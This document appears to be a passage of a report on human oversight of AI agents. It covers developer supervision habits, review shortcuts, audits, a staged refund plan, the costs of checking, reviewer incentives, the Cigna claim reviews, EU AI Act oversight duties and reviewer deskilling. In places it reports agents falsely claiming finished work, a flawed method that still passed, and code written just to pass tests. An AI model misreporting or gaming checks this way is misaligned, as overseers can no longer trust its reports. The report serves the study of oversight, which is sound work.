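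Many developers would rather check at chosen moments than watch throughout. *Hedwig* (2026), a study of how much independence to give coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. However, an agent can pause only for ambiguities it detects, so it will carry on if it confidently misreads an instruction.

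### Do experienced users watch better or just less?

The largest study of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data from millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all the agent's actions about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user), and more experienced users in about 9%.

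In Anthropic's interpretation, people learn to supervise more efficiently by monitoring the agent and stepping in when it matters, instead of approving every harmless command. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this interpretation some support.

The other interpretation is that people stop checking. They may tire of the prompts, turn them off and interrupt only when a problem is too obvious to miss. People can make some interruptions without scrutinizing the work. For example, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help.

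Interruptions could increase even if users were watching less closely. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, but with automatic approval they can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

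The study didn't measure how many mistakes users caught, so better data on interruptions alone wouldn't show which of the two readings is right. As with rejections, a user who stops serious mistakes and one who only stops slow runs can have the same interruption rate. To find out, someone would have to identify the harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and count how many each group stopped.

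Two other figures from the study are just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, but people may also have become less vigilant. On Anthropic's service for other companies' software, human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step is harder in a long task, but a long task also gives mistakes more time to build up.

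Anthropic, which sells the agent, argues from these findings that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. There are good reasons to doubt such a rule, including that people often give approval prompts little scrutiny. The rise in interruptions adds little to the case against the rule, since it fits both readings.

### Review of the finished work

When the agent stops, the person can look at the whole result and try it out. Changes to files are easy to discard at this point, but the agent has already sent any payments or messages. Sheridan's framework included this kind of assessment in monitoring, but the developers that Park and colleagues observed treated it as a separate stage. One of them explained that a plan can't capture everything a person wants, so the agent guesses the rest, and the guesses only become visible in the result.

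Review was also the form of oversight the Microsoft interviewees talked about most, and they found it tiring. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size because they didn't know the code the agent had written. After each correction, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had altered something else. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

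So people take shortcuts. Besides relying on the plan, the Microsoft interviewees treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, and one developer thought people could stop reading the code entirely if they could guarantee good tests. But a test checks only what its writer thought of. Suppose the agent assumes that two equal payments by one customer within a minute are a double charge. It writes code that removes the second payment and a test that confirms the removal. The test passes, but if a customer really bought two identical gifts, one of them is now missing from the records. Someone who knows the shop should read the tests, or preferably write a few, before trusting the result.

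Another shortcut was to skim the agent's summary, its reasoning or the names of the parts it had added. Skimming can reveal a missing or unnecessary part, but the summary may be wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

The developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when their answers agreed. Such agreement is some evidence that the answers are right, but very little if the two agents make the same mistakes.

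Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything. That argument is persuasive for a prototype, which some developers were happy to let an agent build with hardly any supervision. For code that handles payments, it matters how many errors each shortcut lets through, and the interviews couldn't measure that.

### Audit of the records

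An audit uses records of the agent's actions to reconstruct how it did the work, perhaps weeks later and on a sample of tasks. It is usually too late to prevent the harm, but it can find faults that a review of the result would miss. In another task at the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance that fly was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the mistake only when it looked at how the agent had reached the number.

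Passi and Singh use a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, to show how much reading a review can involve. Researchers asked the system which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is quicker but unreliable, because its explanation can be incomplete or false. The organisation needs to be logging what the agent does before anything goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

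Logs can also give false comfort if nobody reads them. An audit is useful when its findings change how people delegate the next task. Similarly, some developers in the study by Park and colleagues reviewed an agent's work and then added what they had learned to the agent's standing instructions.

### A database change from start to finish

Suppose the fault in the online shop has charged 400 customers twice, and the extra charges average $50. An agent has to find the duplicate payments, refund the $20,000 and clean up the records. This may take hundreds of actions, most of which don't need a person's attention. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions on its service for other companies' software appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job with 1,000 actions would contain about eight irreversible ones, though the share will differ between tasks and the estimate comes from an AI model that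 looked at actions one at a time.

The shop should divide the task by how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could reverse it, because the name of a command is a poor guide to either. Anthropic has used a scale of harm on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. On that scale, deleting 400 payments would score 7 in the live database but close to 0 in a disposable copy.

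| Step | Possible loss | Can the shop undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a copy of the database | Some wasted time | Yes, with a new copy | Limits only: no access to the live database |
| Define a duplicate payment | Errors in every later step | Yes, by editing the plan | Someone who knows the payments approves the plan |
| List the duplicates on the copy | A wrong list | Yes, by running it again | Review the total and compare a sample with the bank's records |
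| Mark the duplicates in the live database | Wrong accounts for a while | Yes, if the agent records each change | Approve once, watch the count, and stop if it passes 400 |
| Refund the customers | Up to $20,000 | Rarely | Approve and check a first batch of 20, then approve the rest |
| Delete the marked payments for good | Lost payment history | Only from a backup | Wait a month, then have a second person approve |

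The first batch of refunds puts only about $1,000 at risk, and it may reveal a mistake that nobody noticed in the list. Marking the payment records a month before deleting them also limits the harm from a mistake, because customers or the accountant can object while the change is still reversible. Limiting harm in these ways often takes less work than checking more carefully. Developers seem to want such protections too. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more freedom, 59% of the answers mentioned firmer limits, a clearer view of what the agent does or a way to undo it.

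A backup offers only limited protection. If the shop restores Tuesday night's copy on Thursday, it recovers the deleted payments but loses all of Wednesday's orders, unless someone picks out the missing rows by hand. Before the final deletion, someone should test restoring the payments from the backup to a separate database.

The approvals also apply only to the work that people saw. If the agent rewrites its program after they have reviewed the list, say to fix a crash, it should produce a new list on the copy, and someone should review it before any money moves. At the end of the month, an auditor can compare a sample of the refunds with the bank's records and check the log for anything the agent did outside the plan.

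## Deciding how much to spend on checking

Nearly every step in the shop's plan for the duplicate payments takes up somebody's time. Whether a check is worth that time depends on four numbers. It pays when:

error rate × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its items wrong and each error that gets through costs $2,000. A check takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, so it costs $10. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $32 per item on average, well over the cost of the check. Among Anthropic's paid testers, 13.6% refused the planted command. A reviewer who caught errors at that rate would save only about $5.40 per item, less than the check costs.

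Adding more poor checks doesn't help. A second reviewer with the same low catch rate would find 13.6% of the errors that the first one missed, which saves $4.70 for another $10. Ten such reviewers in a row would catch 77% of the errors, but they would cost $100 per item and save about $31. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that they don't all miss the same errors. In this example a $10 check needs a catch rate of at least 25% to break even. Below that, the organisation should improve the check, make it cheaper or drop it. (A glance that costs 50 cents and catches 13.6% is a bargain.)

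False alarms add to the cost of checking. If the good reviewer also rejects 5% of the correct items, and redoing each one costs $50, that adds about $2.50 per item checked. A false-alarm rate of 40% would add nearly $20 per item and wipe out most of the benefit. Catching an error may also save less than the full loss, since someone still has to fix the error.

If the agent's error rates were at the upper bounds from the shop's trial of 100 requests, a check that catches 80% of errors would be worth about $1 for a small refund (one minute of the reviewer's time), $18 for a medium refund and $361 for a large one. The last figure is high mainly because the shop tested only five large refunds. Testing 60 without finding an error would lower it to about $39, so the shop should test more large refunds before it hires anyone to check them.

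### How long a check should take

A longer check usually catches more, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a common formula for this, in which the catch rate is 1 − e^(−αs). Here s is the effort spent on checking and α is how good the reviewer is at finding errors. If s is in minutes and a ten-minute check catches 80%, α is about 0.16, and the earlier example gives these results:

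| Length of check | Catch rate | Saved per item | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15% | $5.90 | $1 | $4.90 |
| 5 minutes | 55% | $22.10 | $5 | $17.10 |
| 10 minutes | 80% | $32.00 | $10 | $22.00 |
| 20 minutes | 96% | $38.40 | $20 | $18.40 |
| 30 minutes | 99% | $39.70 | $30 | $9.70 |

The net gain is highest between 11 and 12 minutes, when another minute of checking would find less than $1 worth of errors. The formula is only a convenient approximation. A reviewer who needs five minutes to understand a change will catch almost nothing in that time, so for them a short check may be worse than none.

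If the agent improves until only 0.2% of its items are wrong, every figure in the "saved" column falls to a tenth. The first minute would then save about 60 cents and cost $1, so no check of any length would save more than it costs. An organisation that checks less as its AI gets better isn't necessarily under-investing in oversight, but it can't tell whether it is without estimating the possible losses.

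### Why organisations spend too little

Most organisations measure what they produce and not the losses they avoid. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's staff now produce more code per person, close more sales and process more contracts. A reviewer who spends an hour stopping a bad change lowers the amount of code produced per person, and none of these measures includes the loss the reviewer prevented.

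Checking is also often extra work that nobody has set aside time for. Glean, which sells AI software to businesses, surveyed 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia for its 2026 *Work AI Index*. Their estimates averaged 6.4 hours a week for giving AI systems context, checking the output and correcting errors. Crick (2026), in *Botsitting*, urges caution about this figure because Glean has a commercial interest and people remember their working time poorly. The figure also combines checking with preparation, and it can't show whether 6.4 hours is too much or too little.

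A 2026 paper co-written by Crick uses the word "botsitting" for the unplanned work that falls to people when the official arrangements for checking AI turn out to be incomplete. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common this is. But its distinction between planned and unplanned checking is useful to anyone who sets a budget, because unplanned checking is the easiest kind to cut by accident. A manager who sees only that a report now takes an hour instead of a day may assign eight reports, without knowing that the hour depended on somebody checking the sources in the evening.

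Workers may not notice how long checking takes either. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers misjudged their own time, which is a reason not to base a checking budget on people's estimates of how long checking takes.

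Qi and Wang present a mathematical model of a worker with limited time, who can put more effort into each project or take on more projects. As the AI gets better, it makes sense to do more projects with less effort on each. But a worker who overrates the AI cuts effort too far, and over some range a better AI then leads to worse results overall. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly. The model isn't based on data, so it can't show how often this happens.

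Finally, the organisation may not bear the loss from an error, or may bear it only much later. If customers bear 90% of the $2,000 loss, the 80% check is still worth $32 in total but only $3.20 to the organisation, which will see a $10 check as a waste. A delay has a similar effect when a manager is judged on this quarter's results and the error surfaces next year.

### Seconds per claim at Cigna

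Claim reviews at the American health insurer Cigna are a well-known example of very short reviews whose errors harm someone other than the reviewer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes the company's system, PxDx. Software compared the test or treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

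That adds up to about 100 hours. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have caught almost no wrongful rejections, and by the cost test their signatures were worth almost nothing as a check. The signatures could still be valuable to Cigna if the law or the insurance contract required a doctor's decision. A patient whose claim was wrongly rejected had to pay the bill or appeal, and the journalists reported that Cigna expected only about 5% to appeal.

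Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. The speed of the reviews also isn't a measure of how many rejections were wrong, since a simple matching rule can be right most of the time. Customers in California sued in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead, without deciding whether the claims were true.

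### Why attention costs more as errors get rarer

An organisation that sets aside enough money for checking still has to get people to look carefully at work that is almost always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that getting people to do this becomes more expensive as AI improves, and call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) set out a general version of the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

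The AI makes an error with probability p. The reviewer chooses an amount of effort e, which has a personal cost c(e), and finds an error, if there is one, with probability q(e). The organisation can't observe the effort, only whether the final item is right, so it pays a reward R for every right item. The reviewer's expected gain per item is:

R × [1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e)

Extra effort raises the expected reward only through p × q(e), the chance that there is an error and the reviewer finds it. The reviewer will keep adding effort until the extra reward equals the extra cost, which gives:

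R = c′(e) / [p × q′(e)]

So when errors are half as common, the organisation has to double the reward to get the same effort. In the earlier example, the ten-minute check raises the chance that an item is right from 98% to 99.6%. If the check costs the reviewer $10 worth of effort, the reward for each correct item must be at least $10 / 0.016 = $625, and a reviewer who did nothing would still collect it 98% of the time. With an error rate of 0.2%, the reward would have to be $6,250. No organisation would pay these rewards for a check that saves $32 in the first case and $3.20 in the second. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might delay using the AI, use it without checks and accept some failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

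These sums depend on the strong assumptions that the reviewer cares only about money and effort, knows how rare errors are, and can't be fined. If the organisation could fine the reviewer $625 for every error that got through, a careful reviewer would lose only $2.50 per item on average, and a basic payment of $12.50 would be enough. Few employers can impose fines that large, but many reviewers take pride in their work or worry about their reputation, and software can at least record whether someone opened the file. Attention would cost $625 if an employer relied only on rewards for correct results.

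Yin and colleagues also consider more elaborate rewards, such as a bonus for a long run of correct items. They prove that the payment still has to grow without limit as errors become rarer, as long as it depends only on accuracy, but the minimum growth they prove for these schemes is much slower. It follows the logarithm of 1/p, which rises by a factor of only 1.6 when the error rate p falls from 2% to 0.2%. The real increase could be larger, but the problem may be far milder than it looks from the simple reward alone.

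Their remedy is to seed the real work with known errors and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If the organisation plants an error in 5% of items, the ten-minute check has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of earning the bonus. A $250 bonus then makes the check worth the reviewer's effort, and costs the organisation about $10 per item plus the work of planting the errors. This calculation doesn't depend on the real error rate, so the cost of motivating the check doesn't rise as the AI improves.

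This may still cost more than it saves. At an error rate of 0.2%, the organisation would pay $10 per item to save $3.20. The scheme also fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes. They tested the scheme on real survey and protein data, but with simulated reviewers whose effort followed a formula.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested real people and found that they tended to accept the AI's recommendations when nothing rewarded them for checking. Bonuses tied to the AI's confidence improved how well people and AI performed together. The bonuses also made the work more demanding, so participants completed fewer tasks, and some relied less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon suggests making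 inspection faster and easier, a remedy that needs less careful tuning. If a better display cut the ten-minute check to two minutes without lowering the catch rate, the reward needed to motivate it would fall by four fifths.

### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's study of its own workforce shows that AI agents can produce far more work than people have time to check. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, the agents employees ran in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week of their agents' output. Reading it would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

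The researchers estimated the reading time by counting the tokens (pieces of words) that the agents produced and assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Careful code review is much slower than that, but a lot of the output, such as abandoned attempts and routine test results, may not need reading. At 250 words a minute, an engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of the output, and one who read for ten hours a week would get through 2.4%.

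Choosing what to read matters far more than reading a little faster. Suppose 2.4% of the output carries half of the expected loss because it affects payments, passwords or customer records. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in what they read would prevent 40% of the loss by reading exactly that part, but only about 2% by reading a random selection of the same size.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that the agents in the study spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. This figure alone is not a strong argument for fewer checks because, as Hochstein points out, the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm by itself. If the wait delays something valuable, that delay should be weighed along with the reviewer's time when deciding whether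 to check.

The share of employees' interactive sessions classed as "meta-work", the study's term for managing agents, also rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. According to a Korean summary of the study's methods, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), an automated classifier labelled 2,000 one-line summaries of conversations. It counted reviewing work for other agents, planning, writing instructions and building dashboards as meta-work, so only part of the 22% was checking. The figure is a share of sessions, not working hours, and outsiders can't break it down further because Anthropic hasn't released the underlying data.

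### The case for reading less

Some teams have concluded that people shouldn't read most AI-written code. StrongDM, a company whose software controls who can access a firm's systems, described one such team in February 2026. The team's rules barred humans from writing or reviewing code. Instead, the team wrote scenarios of what a user should be able to do and stored them apart from the code, so that the agents couldn't write code just to pass them. An AI model judged whether the software satisfied the scenarios. The team also built imitations of outside services such as Slack so that it could run the scenarios thousands of times without doing harm.

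This team had replaced one kind of check with another, expensive one. It recommended spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which covers both writing and testing the code. By the cost test, this can be worth the money because each automated run of a scenario costs very little. But the team was describing its own methods and published no catch rate, so readers can't compare the scenarios with a human reviewer.

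Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, argues more generally that much of the alarm about AI agents is a moral panic, and that managers should treat delegating to them like any other delegation. He would give agents work that is bounded, observable, reversible and open to objective checks. These conditions make it easier to pass the cost test without a human reader, because errors in reversible work cost less and objective checks catch more errors for less money. He would not let agents take final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions, so his argument supports reading less of the shop's code for displaying products, but not less of its code for refunds.

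There is also evidence that people can read AI work selectively. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones. When work was divided this way, also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. The division works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which an organisation has to measure for its own tasks.

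The best evidence for reading less of agents' code comes from Anthropic's study. For each engineer, the study compared code from agents with code the engineer wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the project. According to the Korean summary, there was no difference in how often people deleted or reversed the two kinds. If agents' code is no worse than people's, it is hard to see why it should need more reading.

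The comparison has three weaknesses. It measured the code after whatever checks Anthropic already used, and engineers chose which tasks to give the agents, so it doesn't show how unread code would have done. One of its main measures was how much code people deleted within 90 days, which misses any fault that nobody had noticed by then. And an equal rate of errors doesn't mean an equal number. The study found that engineers were making 5.1 times as many changes as in December 2025. If the share of faulty changes stayed the same, the number of faults rose fivefold too. (Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, trusts the figure of 5.1 less than any other in the study.)

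First-hand accounts can also mislead because rare losses can dominate the average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $100 each and the other one costs $1.9 million. The average is still $2,000, so the $10 check with an 80% catch rate is still worth $32. A team that handles 5,000 items a year without reading them, with an error rate of 2%, will make about 100 errors. The chance that none of them costs $1.9 million is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. About nine in ten such teams could therefore truthfully report that not reading the items for a year had cost them about $10,000 and saved $50,000 in reviewers' time. Averaged across all such teams, the errors would cost $200,000 per team per year.

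A run of 100 minor errors is still consistent with up to 3% of errors being ruinous, by the rule of three. A team therefore can't tell from one good year whether its work can produce ruinous errors. But it can often tell which parts of the code could cause a very large loss, and it should keep reading those parts.

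## Choosing reviewers and giving them power to refuse

Whoever reads those parts of the code needs more than time to do it well. Suppose the online shop asks Clara, who answers customers' emails, to approve the agent's larger refunds. She has to know the refund policy well enough to recognise a bad decision. She also has to see the order, the customer's messages and the payment record, because the agent's summary may leave out the problem. If she has doubts, she must be able to stop the payment herself without it counting against her.

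### What goes wrong when something is missing

A reviewer who doesn't know the task will usually still find things to correct. If Clara is unsure of the refund policy, she may improve the tone of the agent's emails while approving refunds that the policy forbids. Her manager can spot this by checking whether she often changes wording but rarely changes a decision. Experience with similar work may not be enough, since Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts also over-rely on AI, especially on tasks slightly outside their own field.

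If Clara can see only the agent's summary, her reasons for approving a refund will tend to repeat it. If she lacks the authority to stop a payment, she can object, but the payment goes out before anyone reads her objection, or a manager releases it without looking at the order. The shop can check for this by counting how many of her refusals other people reverse and recording whether they examined any evidence first.

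Penalties for refusing are often small and unintended. Suppose Clara can approve a refund with one click but has to spend 15 minutes writing a justification to refuse one. She handles 100 refunds a day and doubts ten of them. Refusing all ten would take two and a half hours, so she will probably refuse only the two or three she is surest about. Nearly all of her refusals will then turn out to be right, partly because she approved the other refunds she doubted, so her record will make her look more skilled than she is.

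Organisations have good reason to examine overrides, because people sometimes reject sound advice out of prejudice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend that organisations monitor overrides and let users justify them. The shop could do this without making refusal harder by asking Clara to explain a random tenth of her decisions, approvals and refusals alike. She would spend the same two and a half hours writing. The shop would learn her reasons for only about one refusal a day instead of ten, but it would also learn why she approves things.

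Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer shouldn't benefit when the work is approved, and that organisations should remove output targets that discourage scrutiny. If Clara's bonus depends on how many refunds she closes, every refusal costs her money. They also warn that managers may use records of how people review to rate their performance. A reviewer who expects this has a reason to keep her refusal rate close to everyone else's.

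### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act sets similar conditions for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent probably isn't one. Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

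Article 14 mainly concerns the company that makes the system. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
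- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate.

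The wording on automation bias is weak. It requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias, but a person can know about a bias and still have it. It would also be hard to prove that the bias had affected a particular decision, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains with the example of hiring. To show that an overseer wrongly followed the AI, you have to know what the right decision was. EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics, so there may be no agreed answer to compare the decision with.

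Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union changed the timetable in July 2026, less than a month before Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect for the first group of systems.

| Duty | Where it applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | AI systems in general | Since 2 February 2025, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
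| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older systems | High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore introduce a hiring system in November 2027 and remain exempt from the oversight rules while its design stays much the same. The softer Article 4 requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

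EU data protection law already restricts machines from making decisions alone when those decisions significantly affect a person. Regulators don't accept a token review as a way around this, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

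Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can make things worse. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws and bills, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a single decision, as when a judge considers whether to follow an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial.

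He finds that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. If so, he argues, the rules give false security, because a government can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that someone checks it. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision. The shop would be doing the same if it bought an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong, justified the purchase by saying that Clara checks them, and then blamed her for the errors she missed.

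The reviewer may not feel responsible either, and may leave responsibility with the organisation that is relying on their review. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that people don't necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, and suggested that they pass the responsibility to whoever is in charge.

Green would let an agency use an algorithm with human oversight, but only after the public had reviewed and approved a written justification. The agency would have to explain why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. Adding a reviewer wouldn't make an algorithm acceptable if it violated basic rights or was untrustworthy.

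Others think that oversight rules can be made to work. *Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act, treats human oversight as a means to fairness, which includes accountability and empathy as well as protection from discrimination. On this view, a reviewer has some value beyond catching errors, because she has listened to the applicant and can answer for the decision. Gaudeul and colleagues would keep human oversight but add training, guidance on when to override, and regular checks of the final decisions.

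The AI Act also addresses part of Green's objection. Article 14 is meant especially for risks that remain after the maker has met the other requirements, so having a reviewer isn't supposed to excuse a faulty system. Article 26 requires the organisation to give the reviewer authority and support, which makes it harder to blame a powerless employee.

But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or requires anyone to measure how many they do. Until regulators or courts decide what effective oversight means, an organisation can argue that a trained reviewer with a stop button is enough, however few errors she stops. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It gives no figures, but this is the false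 security that Green had in mind. His demand for evidence before a system goes into use would close the gap, and supporters of the rules have little reason to oppose it. The World Economic Forum article similarly proposes that reviewers should have to demonstrate that they can override the system.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct a discriminatory AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. They also each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

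The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The researchers randomly assigned them to use no AI, the fair AI or the generic AI, with about 470 people in each group. They told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much a chosen borrower had paid back.

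People followed the fair and the generic AI equally often, but didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The researchers conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

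Even this slight influence affected who was chosen. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the paper, turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The longer report is less clear, because its detailed results show that both AIs reduced discrimination against men overall and that a bias against women appeared among male participants. Both publications found that the generic AI led to discrimination against Italians. Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with either AI as with none.

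This is good evidence that professionals don't automatically filter out an AI's prejudices, even after a warning, but weaker evidence about human oversight under better conditions. The participants were asked to choose applicants who would perform well, and nobody rewarded them for being fair or gave them rules on when to override the AI. The applicants' work was adding up numbers, which isn't something a human resources manager knows how to judge. By the criteria in Clara's case, the participants had the authority to refuse but lacked the relevant knowledge and had no incentive to correct the bias.

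The researchers also asked the professionals how much they had relied on the AI and how fair they thought it was. Those with the generic AI rated it about as fair as the others rated theirs, and people who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An organisation therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they rely on AI too much.

The best-known finding about company interests comes from follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, not from the experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer, didn't express willingness to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a news summary of the study, repeats this without mentioning how few people the researchers interviewed. Interviews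 with 13 volunteers can't establish how common the attitude is, but it is a plausible result of asking employees to oversee a system that their employer chose. The interviewees also wanted more guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether the final decisions had been right, both of which an employer can provide.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A reviewer who knows the task when she is appointed may not know it as well later. Bainbridge argues that operators lose the skills they no longer use, and this applies to anyone who stops doing a job in order to check it. In the World Economic Forum article's example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may lose the feel for what a contract has strategically left out.

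The most widely discussed evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

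The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but AI may not have caused it. The study was observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could be responsible. Critics pointed to the doctors' workload. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, even though such tools usually help doctors find more. This smaller gap could be chance.

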